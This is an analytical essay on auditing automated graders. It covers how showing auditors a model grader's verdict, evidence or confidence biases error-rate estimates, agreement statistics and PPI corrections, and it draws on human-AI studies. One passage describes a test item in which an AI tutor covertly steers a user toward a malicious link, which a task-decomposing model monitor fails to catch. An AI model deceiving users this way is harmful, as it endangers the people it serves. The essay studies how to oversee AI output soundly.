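Grammatical annotation has detailed rules, so it is closer to checking code or a proof. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested five students who had trained for two months and then annotated sentences for five more months. The students had to identify each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two. Two automatic parsers, Turbo and RBG, had analysed the same 360 sentences.

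For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another reviewed it. Two more students each reviewed the output of one parser. No reviewer knew whether the analysis came from a person or a parser. This produced three answer keys. The table shows the share of words for which each parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

| Parser | Key from a human analysis | Key from reviewing this parser | Key from reviewing the other parser |
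|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

Turbo's measured error rate fell from 17.7% to 10.8% when the answer key came from people who had corrected Turbo's output. The fifth student compared the keys wherever they differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human one in 57% to 64% of cases. That preference rose to between 74% and 85% where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the parsers had given, so the reviewers had let through real mistakes. Where both parsers had given the same answer, the preference was close to even, and some of those answers were probably acceptable alternatives.

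The human key isn't perfectly neutral, because its reviewer saw another person's analysis and may have anchored on it. But the two parsers scored almost equally against that key, while against each of the other keys one parser scored about four points higher. An organiser who compares two graders but shows auditors only one grader's verdicts could get a similarly false ranking.

### The error rate among 400 passes

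The grader passed 400 of the 500 solutions in the batch, and 40 of those 400 are flawed, so the true rate of false passes is 10%. The blind auditor, who catches 80% of flawed solutions and wrongly faults 5% of sound ones, reports a rate of 12.5%.

Now suppose the auditor sees "pass" beside each solution, demands more evidence before reporting a flaw, and searches a little less. The auditor catches only 50% of the flawed solutions and faults 2% of the sound ones. That makes 20 + 7 = 27 reported false passes, or 6.8%.

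Both figures are wrong, and by similar amounts. The blind audit overstates the grader's error rate because the auditor's false alarms outnumber the flaws the auditor missed, while the unblinded audit understates it. A further judgement on each disagreement could remove the false alarms from either total, but it wouldn't recover flaws the auditor never reported.

Even an unbiased auditor would understate the error rate after seeing the verdicts. The ideal auditor, who catches 64% of the false passes and faults 1.7% of the sound solutions after seeing "pass", would report a rate of 7.9%. So training auditors to give the verdict its proper weight would not make an unblinded count accurate.

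### Correcting the rate

If the auditor's own error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the auditor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the auditor wrongly faults. Every reported flaw is either a hit or a false alarm, so

observed rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

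true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders, and Lee and colleagues use the same correction, in different notation, to adjust a grader's raw pass rate. Here it is applied to the auditor instead of the grader.

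The correction recovers the true 10% from the blind audit and also from the unblinded one: (0.068 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.10. The true rate can therefore be recovered even when the verdict is displayed, but the correction needs the rates that apply when the auditor has seen "pass". If the organiser measured the auditor's rates in a blind test and applied them to the unblinded audit, the result would be (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.024. This would move the estimate from 6.8% to 2.4%, further from the true 10%.

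This mistake is easy to make because the natural way to measure an auditor's hit rate is to test them on solutions whose correct labels are known, with no verdicts attached. To measure the hit rate after a "pass", the organiser needs flawed solutions that the grader really passed, and the purpose of the audit is to find those.

Even with the matching rates, the unblinded estimate is less precise. If the 400 passes are a random sample from a much larger set, sampling error alone gives the corrected blind estimate a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points and the corrected unblinded estimate one of about 2.6. The displayed verdict narrows the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from 0.75 to 0.48, and dividing by a smaller gap magnifies random error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this gap is small.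 If the two rates were equal, the auditor's reports would carry no information about flaws and the formula would divide by zero.

The correction can also produce impossible results. If only 2% of the grader's passes were flawed, the unblinded auditor would report about 3%, and correcting this with the blind-test rates would give −2.7%. The organiser can at least see from a negative result that something is wrong, unless the software replaces it with zero. Small samples can also lead to negative results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a model that judged whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For films, one of the judge's two rates was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

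That evaluation also used a labelling form that displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges has an anchoring effect. The human labels showed 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Both counts are probably too low, so any correction based on them would start from understated error rates.

No correction can recover the error rate when a review detects no flaws. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 analysis of automated judges for transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects but human review confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula returns zero or less, however low the assumed hit rate. An auditor who approves every displayed pass would also leave the organiser with an observed rate of zero that the formula cannot correct.

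The formula also assumes that the hit and false-alarm rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured a GPT-5.4 classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Human auditors' rates are unlikely to be constant if the flaws differ in difficulty.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how the type of mistake affects whether people catch it. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as the AI's answer, but the researchers had planted the mistakes themselves. Workers caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught 31% of the mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the rules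 for what counted as a valid figure. The experiment had no unaided group, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from seeing the AI's answer.

Suppose an organiser measures a hit rate of 56.5% on an even mix of misspelt figures and rule mistakes, but the grader's real false passes are all rule mistakes. If the true rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 2%, the auditor reports 4.9%, which the formula corrects to only 5.3%. This could easily happen with model graders, because a capable one should catch the simple slips and miss the conceptual errors.

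Details of the form can also change the rates. When workers had to supply the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. Seeing three correct or three incorrect figures first made no clear difference. This somewhat eases the worry that a misleading start sets an auditor's trust for the rest of the session, though three items is a short start.

### Numeric scores

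For scores, anchoring can be written as a weighted average. Let *h* be the score the auditor would give blind, *g* the grader's score, and λ the anchoring weight, between 0 and 1. The auditor who sees *g* records

*y* = (1 − λ)*h* + λ*g*.

If the grader gives an answer 8, the auditor would have given it 5 without seeing that score, and λ is 0.4, the recorded score is 6.2. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, moving the anchor by 55 points moved the median estimate by 20, a λ of about 0.36. Auditors who have studied an answer should have a lower λ than people guessing at facts they don't know, but this result means 0.4 isn't absurd.

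Subtracting the grader's score from both sides gives

*y* − *g* = (1 − λ)(*h* − *g*).

The difference between auditor and grader is multiplied by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.4, the audit measures only 60% of the grader's error on each item, and therefore 60% of its average error.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates an average from many machine predictions and a smaller set of human labels, depends directly on the difference between human and grader scores. In its basic form, it adds the average human-minus-grader difference from the audited sample to the grader's average score over all items. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites PPI as one of several methods that use human labels to correct imperfect automated labels and produce reliable results.

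Suppose the grader's average over a large set of answers is 7.4, while blind auditors would average 6.4. The correction should be −1.0, but with a λ of 0.4 it is −0.6, so the PPI estimate is 6.8. Anchoring also shrinks the margin of error. If the blind differences have a standard deviation of 2, the anchored differences have one of 1.2, and for a sample of 100 answers the 95% margin falls from about 0.39 to about 0.24. The anchored interval therefore runs from about 6.6 to 7.0 and excludes the correct value of 6.4. Collecting more labels would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

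A test of whether the grader is biased would still work in this example, because the average difference and its standard error shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays at 5. The audit would correctly show that the grader is too generous but would understate the size of the bias.

A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. (Papers usually write this weight as λ too, but it doesn't measure anchoring.) Anchored scores follow the grader's more closely, so PPI++ tends to give the grader more weight. No choice of weight removes the bias, because the method estimates the average of whatever scores the auditors recorded.

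If λ were constant and known, the organiser could correct the average difference by dividing it by 1 − λ. In practice, λ probably varies with the auditor, the difficulty of the item and the size of the disagreement. A positive λ is not necessarily a fault, because the grader's score contains information and a weighted average can be a better final score than the auditor's blind one. But PPI goes wrong because it treats the auditor's score as an independent check when the grader's score is already part of it.

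As λ approaches 1, the human score adds nothing to the automated one. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a possible example from the TREC 2024 evaluation of search systems. The organisers of that evaluation let people edit relevance labels suggested by a language model, and saw no "obvious tangible benefits over fully automatic processes". Anchoring might explain this, or the automatic labels may have needed little editing.

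### Why agreement rises

Audit reports often give kappa instead of an error rate. It is defined as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept the same overall pass rate but assigned the passes at random. This stops a pair of judges from looking reliable just because both pass nearly everything. It does nothing about copying. An auditor who copies the verdict agrees with the grader far more often than chance predicts, and kappa counts all of that as real agreement.

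If an auditor copies the grader on a share *c* of items and judges the rest independently, with the overall pass rates unchanged, kappa rises from its blind value κ to *c* + (1 − *c*)κ. By this formula, the increase from 0.44 to 0.72 that Choi and colleagues observed would occur if the specialists copied GPT-4 on about half of their decisions. The same increase could also occur if they were nudged a little on many decisions, or if they accepted good suggestions after some thought.

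The batch of 500 shows how misleading the result can be. The blind auditor upholds 350 of the grader's 400 passes and 76 of its 100 fails. The auditor who sees the verdicts upholds 373 passes and, we assume, 96 fails, including three of the five false fails. The last column compares the grader with the correct labels.

| | Blind audit | Verdicts shown | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes, as a share of passes | 12.5% | 6.8% | 10% |
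| Agreement with the grader | 85% | 94% | 91% |
| Kappa with the grader | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The unblinded audit gives a higher kappa than a perfect auditor would, and the blind audit gives a lower one, because every time the blind auditor misjudges an item that the grader got right, it counts as a disagreement. A low kappa in a blind audit may therefore be due as much to the auditor's mistakes as to the grader's.

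Agreement between auditors also rises. Two people working separately with the blind auditor's error rates would have a kappa of about 0.59. If both saw the verdicts and responded as in the example, their kappa would be about 0.78, although each would miss half of the false passes instead of a fifth. Beck and colleagues caution that high agreement, which organisers commonly treat as a sign of good labels, may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about their workers.

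### The rule in diagnostic-test research

Medical researchers who evaluate a diagnostic test face the same problem. They compare the test with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the disease. In an audit, the grader's verdict corresponds to the test and the auditor's judgement to the reference standard.

QUADAS-2, a checklist for judging the quality of such research, includes a question on whether researchers interpreted the reference standard "without knowledge of the results of the index test", meaning the test under evaluation. The review *Small Intestinal Bacterial Overgrowth in People with Cystic Fibrosis* answered yes for all nine studies it assessed with the checklist. *Updating QUADAS*, by Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, lists the same rule among the 14 items of the original 2003 checklist. Another of those items requires that the test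 not form part of the reference standard. An audit label that is partly the grader's own score comes close to breaking that rule too. The University of Bristol lists a third version, QUADAS-3, published in February 2026.

Hiding the verdict from auditors is not enough if the reference labels share the machine's mistakes for another reason. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI classifier. The X-rays came from the same public collection as the labels used to train the classifier. Judged by that collection's labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Three doctors then relabeled the X-rays without seeing the old labels or the AI's output, and found 23 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only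 from 78.4% to 80.8% with the AI, which could be chance.

This is weak evidence that the original labels favored the AI. The odds of a correct answer rose by 23% under the old labels and 16% under the new ones, not a big difference, and the new comparison had barely half as many X-rays. The doctors also disagreed a good deal before they discussed the cases (kappa 0.38). But the risk applies to model graders. If auditors check a grader against reference answers that a similar model wrote, even a blind audit may miss the errors the two models share.

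Little direct evidence shows what happens when researchers break the blinding rule. A 2004 review by Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, found limited evidence on review bias, the distortion from reading one result while knowing the other. It found none on the effect of making the test part of the reference standard. An update, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), found consistent evidence for several problems, such as the choice of reference standard, but did not list review bias among them.

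The available estimate, from a comparison of 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, uses the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the number of positive results that the reference standard confirms times the number of negative results it confirms, divided by the product of the numbers of false positives and false negatives. As expected, the ratio was higher when the people reading the reference standard knew the test result, about 1.3 times as high as when they did not (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9).

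That is a modest effect. In the batch of 500, showing the verdicts raises the grader's odds ratio from about 22 to about 332, a factor of 15, so the invented auditor is much more easily swayed than the average reader of a medical reference standard. One likely reason is that many reference standards, such as laboratory measurements, leave little room for interpretation. Judging a long answer against a rubric leaves much more, as did labelling interviews and conversations with GPT-4's suggestions in view.

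## Showing the evidence, the confidence or the verdict

Along with its verdict, a model grader often returns other output, such as search results, quotes from the sources it found, its reasoning, and a confidence score. The organiser can choose which of these to show auditors, with or without the verdict.

### Ten displays of one fact-check

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared such displays at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for real users. Three specially trained people had checked each sentence, and their majority label counted as the correct answer.

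An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what they implied, and judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online workers without its help.

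The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, and the AI judged only 60.5% of them correctly. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences because people had the most to add there. They ran ten versions of the task, each with a different group of about 72 workers. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate" between two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how often three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

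| What the workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the small overall improvement over unaided work was not statistically significant. Evidence alone was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI sometimes found good sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

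Search results without the selected quotes made little difference (68.7%). Much of the benefit therefore probably came from picking out the relevant passages. The debate did no better (64.9%). It contained twice as much text as any other display, and workers may have ignored it.

Every display carried a warning that it could be misleading. In another test, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised accuracy from about 61% to 67% among unaided workers, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse. Paying auditors for accuracy may therefore not be enough to stop them following a wrong verdict.

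The researchers also combined human and AI labels, keeping the AI's labels for the sentences it was confident about and using the majority label of several workers for the other 280. With unaided workers, 89.3% of all the labels were correct, compared with 91.3% when workers saw the evidence. Part of the difference may have come from practice, because earlier participants could take part again. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which may have inflated both figures.

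In a further wave with the same pool of workers, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences to 74.1%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A display that helps new auditors may therefore need to change as they improve.

### Reasoning and partial verdicts

Seeing the grader's reasoning might help an auditor find the step where the grader went wrong, or it might just make the verdict more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

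Explanations can also reduce how much evidence people read. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to check eight claims each. Everyone saw an AI's verdict and certainty, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Of the workers given no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those given one. However, the workers given explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Workers accepted 39% of wrong verdicts when given a justification of the verdict, 32% when given an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% when given no explanation.

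This result is more encouraging than the DeepMind result, but the experiment had no group that worked without the verdict. The experiment shows that an explanation may add little harm once the verdict is on screen, if the evidence is easy to reach.

An organiser could also show partial verdicts, such as the grader's decision on each criterion in a rubric. If these disagree, the auditor might look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with used cars. GPT-5.1 judged whether each asking price was reasonable, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. All 240 participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

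Agreement between the partial verdicts was therefore unrelated to accuracy, but participants treated it as confirmation. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 71% to 80%, and lowered the share of wrong advice that they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the partial verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

Across the whole experiment, participants rejected correct advice on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so overriding the AI added more than twice as many errors as it removed. This was still better than overriding at random, which would have added three errors for every one removed, because the advice was correct three times as often as it was wrong.

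Still, participants were only slightly better than random at telling correct advice from wrong advice. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, a *d′* of about 0.3. Participants who saw the partial verdicts and written explanations as well as the combined verdict were hardly any better at this than those who saw only the combined verdict (*d′* of 0.38 versus 0.31). Their final accuracy was higher (67% instead of 62%) mainly because they followed the AI more often. If they had followed it every time, they would have scored 75%.

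The partial verdicts also came from the same model, which could repeat a mistake. Auditors who see that three runs of one grader all returned "pass" could easily give that agreement too much weight.

### Confidence

A confidence score can help an auditor decide where to look hardest, provided that it is well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. Suppose the auditor from the batch of 500, with a *d′* of 2.49, sees a calibrated confidence score with each "pass". An auditor who followed the formula for the best criterion would catch 86% of the false passes marked 60% and only 53% of those marked 95%. Using the score this way is sensible for producing labels, but the auditor will miss more of the grader's confident mistakes.

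Real auditors may not use the score so well. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and the full display showed it as low for all 280 sentences. Workers who saw that display still did significantly worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, also found that displayed confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and that the quality of the AI's explanation mattered more.

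People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score if they find out when the AI was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was correct and immediately learned the answer. Their judgments improved even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Auditors rarely get such feedback because nobody yet knows the correct label, but an organiser could provide it in training by using items with known labels.

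Sometimes a confidence score contains no useful information. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked GPT-5-mini to judge whether AI assistants in 306 conversations were behaving suspiciously. Its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Recalibration cannot fix this, because rescaling the scores does not improve that separation.

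### Candidate answers and subtasks

In the same study, Xu and colleagues tested whether other kinds of help worked on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension, fact-finding and spotting deception. They selected items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and analysed 122 of them. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

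The two answers raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the model got right and from 19.3% to 24.6% on items it got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because 61% of participants adopted one of the model's suggestions even when its main answer was wrong. But on average those participants did no worse than unaided ones, so this isn't over-reliance in the sense of being harmed by a wrong verdict. The second suggestion probably limited the harm because it was sometimes correct, although people tended to favour the first. Low unaided accuracy probably also limited it, because at 19% there were few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to displace. However, on 15 of the 191 low-confidence items, most unaided participants were right,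 but two wrong suggestions misled most assisted participants.

In another version, the model broke each question into an average of about nine subtasks and asked participants for help with those it was unsure about. Participants saw its proposed answers to the subtasks but no overall verdict. The model then combined the results into a final answer. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but overall only 26.3% of the final answers were right.

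The method failed on all 17 deception items. In one, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Auditors who see only a grader's list of criteria could miss a flaw in the same way, even if every verdict is hidden.

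### The break-even accuracy

Whether a displayed verdict improves the final labels depends on how often the grader is right. Let *a* be the grader's accuracy. Let *G* be the gain in the auditor's accuracy on items the grader got right, and *L* the loss on items it got wrong, both compared with working unaided. Showing the verdict changes the auditor's overall accuracy by

*a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L*.

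It therefore pays when *a* × *G* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *L*. Rearranging gives

break-even accuracy = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In the DeepMind experiment, showing the evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised human accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the AI was right, a gain of 14.7 points. It lowered accuracy from 61.5% to about 45% when the AI was wrong, a loss of 16.5 points. At those rates, showing all three improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than 53% of the time (16.5 / 31.2). The AI was right 60.5% of the time, so the net improvement was about 2.4 points (8.9 gained minus 6.5 lost).

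The organiser could also show the evidence alone. Adding the reasoning and verdict to the evidence raised human accuracy by 6.7 points when the AI was right (from 79.3% to 86%) and lowered it by 19 points when the AI was wrong (from 64% to 45%). On these figures, adding them produces better labels if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time (19 / 25.7), and evidence alone is better below that.

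Other experiments had similar results. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), a recommendation made people better at accepting correct AI output but worse at rejecting wrong output. An analysis without a recommendation reduced both kinds of mistake when the AI performed poorly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that, across ten datasets, AI advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. Showing the advice therefore improves accuracy on average if the AI is right more than about 49% of the time, and it was right 77% of the time.

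These thresholds are rough because the groups were small and the gains and losses vary with the auditor and the items. As auditors improve, they gain less from a correct verdict and lose more from a wrong one. Suppose practice raised the DeepMind workers' unaided accuracy to 80% on the sentences the AI got right and 65% on those it got wrong. This split is hypothetical, but it fits their overall score of 74.1%. If the display still moved them to 86% and 45%, the gain would shrink to 6 points and the loss would grow to 20. The break-even would rise to 77%, and showing the verdict on the 280 sentences would lower their accuracy by about 4 points, close to the drop the researchers observed with the full display.

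A grader's accuracy can also vary widely between items. In the later wave, workers with AI assistance outperformed unaided ones overall on the 1,918 sentences, even though the full display lowered performance on the 280 uncertain ones. An organiser could therefore show the verdict only where the grader is reliable, and evidence alone elsewhere.

### The case for showing the verdict

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that the more often people follow an AI, the closer their accuracy gets to the AI's. So when the grader is more accurate than the auditor, the auditor gains on average by moving towards its verdicts, even if they can't tell its good verdicts from its bad ones.

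In the batch of 500, the grader and the blind auditor each get about 45 labels wrong. The auditor who sees the verdicts gets only about 32 wrong, despite catching only half of the false passes. Seeing the verdicts corrects about 28 of the blind auditor's mistakes and adds about 15 new ones. Missed flaws fall from 27 to 22, and wrongly faulted solutions fall from 18 to 10. An organiser who can collect only one judgement per item and wants the best final labels should show this auditor the verdicts.

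One objection is that the organiser could use the grader's labels and do without the auditor. Research on human-AI teams gives this some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations.

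In the batch, the auditor who sees the verdicts beats the grader. But if the two tended to miss the same bugs, the auditor would add less and might even make the labels worse. The organiser should therefore compare the assisted auditor with both the grader alone and the blind auditor.

### Better labels, worse measurement

None of this justifies showing the verdict when the aim is to measure the grader. Correct verdicts can improve the final labels enough to offset the grader mistakes that auditors accept, but they can't correct for those mistakes in an estimate of how many the grader makes.

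The DeepMind figures show how much the two aims can differ. Suppose an organiser estimated the AI's error rate on the 280 sentences by counting each disagreement between worker and AI as an AI error. The true rate was 39.5%. Unaided workers disagreed with the AI on 28.7% of the sentences it got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, so the estimate would be 0.605 × 28.7% + 0.395 × 61.5%, or about 42%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two displays.

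| What the workers saw | Accuracy of their labels | Estimated AI error rate (true rate 39.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 42% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 38% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 26% |

Workers who saw the verdict produced slightly better labels than unaided workers, but they missed more than half of the AI's errors, and an error rate estimated from their labels would have been a third too low. The estimate from the unaided workers' labels is close to the true rate partly by luck, because their false alarms roughly offset the errors they missed. As in any blind audit, that estimate would need correcting for the workers' own error rates.

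Showing only the evidence does well on both counts here, but it isn't the same as blind review. An auditor can often guess the verdict from the quotes the grader selected, and a failed test in a code review reveals it. Also, if the grader passed a false claim because its search missed the one document that refutes the claim, an auditor who reads only the selected evidence is likely to pass it too.

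## Judging first and seeing the verdict afterwards

In sequential review, the auditor answers before seeing the verdict and may then revise the answer. An organiser can use it to get an independent measurement while still letting auditors benefit from the verdict.

### The procedure

Suppose the auditor is checking one of the 500 programming solutions. The auditor reads the code and runs some tests without seeing the grader's verdict, then enters "flawed" or "sound", ideally with a short reason and a confidence rating. The software locks that answer before displaying the verdict. The auditor then confirms the answer or enters a new one, and the software stores both the first and final answers. Without the lock, a revision would overwrite the first answer, and the organiser would have only a label that the verdict may have influenced.

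Storing both answers also allows the organiser to measure that influence. For numeric scores, the anchoring weight λ depends on the auditor's blind score *h*, which is normally unknown once the auditor has seen the grader's score *g*. In sequential review, *h* is the locked score and *y* the revised one, so

λ = (*y* − *h*) / (*g* − *h*).

This λ applies only to sequential review, because the same auditor might have ended up closer to the grader's score if they had seen it at the start.

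### Commitment and search

Auditors who must answer before seeing the verdict have to look for flaws themselves, because they have nothing to copy. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think about the case. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose in medicine, and financial auditors follow a similar order when they form an expectation before reading a client's figure. An early answer also makes a later disagreement more useful. If the auditor has written "the loop skips the last element" and the grader passed the solution, one of them must be wrong about that loop.

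But committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) collects several explanations from psychology. People dislike abandoning something they have put effort into, and they look for evidence that supports what they already think. They regret a reversed decision more, even when reversing it led to a better outcome. Reopening a finished case takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. The auditor's own first answer can also become an anchor, as the first few multiplications did for Tversky and Kahneman's students.

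An ideal auditor would combine the evidence in the item with the evidence in the verdict and reach the same answer whichever came first. If the same people give different final answers under the two orders, they either searched the item differently or gave some of the evidence too much or too little weight in at least one order.

### Whether the first answer survives

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues compared judging invented court cases before and after seeing an AI's verdict. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements, which either all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also gave a rating, which matched the statements in the first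 two cases and contradicted them in the third.

One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or modified that rating. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave a personal judgement with the rating hidden. The table shows how many people were right about the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| Answer | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
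| Personal judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first, before seeing the wrong advice, were much more accurate than people who had already seen it. Once they saw it, their accuracy fell by 23 points, and the remaining lead in their final answers could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.26).

Few people adopted the AI's mistake. In the group that judged first, 32 of the 74 people gave the right final answer and 10 followed the AI, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". When the AI contradicted the witnesses, many people apparently settled for a compromise. Auditors might similarly move from "flawed" to "unsure". If the form offers only pass and fail, it is hard to guess which one those auditors would choose.

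On the other two cases, where the AI's advice was correct, the advantage reversed. Of the people who saw the AI's rating first, 63.2% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it. The 35.1% covers answers given before the advice arrived, so the comparison shows how much correct advice helped, but not that people lose the benefit by receiving it later.

The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and clearer witness statements. Participants gave their personal judgements of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1 when the witnesses suggested innocence and 79.8 when they suggested guilt. People who had already seen the wrong advice averaged 28.2 and 70.8. If the AI's "high" counts as 100 and its "low" as 0, these shifts correspond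 to a λ of about 0.12. This effect is modest, but the statements were meant to make the right answer obvious.

With correct advice, the two groups' judgements no longer differed significantly, perhaps because these cases were easy and left little room for help. On the wrong-advice cases, the early advantage again disappeared when people confirmed or modified the AI's rating. Of those who had judged first, 31.3% were right on all three wrong-advice cases, compared with 29.5% of the others. Accuracy on each case was higher than these figures suggest, because they include only people who were right on all three.

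In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, experts who judged first hardly changed their answers after seeing the AI's. The participants, 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool gave its confidence that each finding was present and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it, and then changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, equal to about 5% of the judgements on which they had disagreed with the AI. Of the 70 changes, 65 moved towards the AI's answer.

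These radiologists had years of experience, so they had better reason to trust themselves than Agudo's participants, who were lay people. The forms also differed, which may matter just as much. A radiologist's provisional diagnosis stood unless the radiologist changed it, whereas Agudo's participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so keeping their own answer meant overriding the AI. But expertise and forms may not be the whole explanation. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which lay people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that it was right 68% of the time. They too changed their answers in only a minority of cases.

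### Whether the final labels improve

The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, while those who judged first reported 65%. The difference came mostly from non-urgent findings. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

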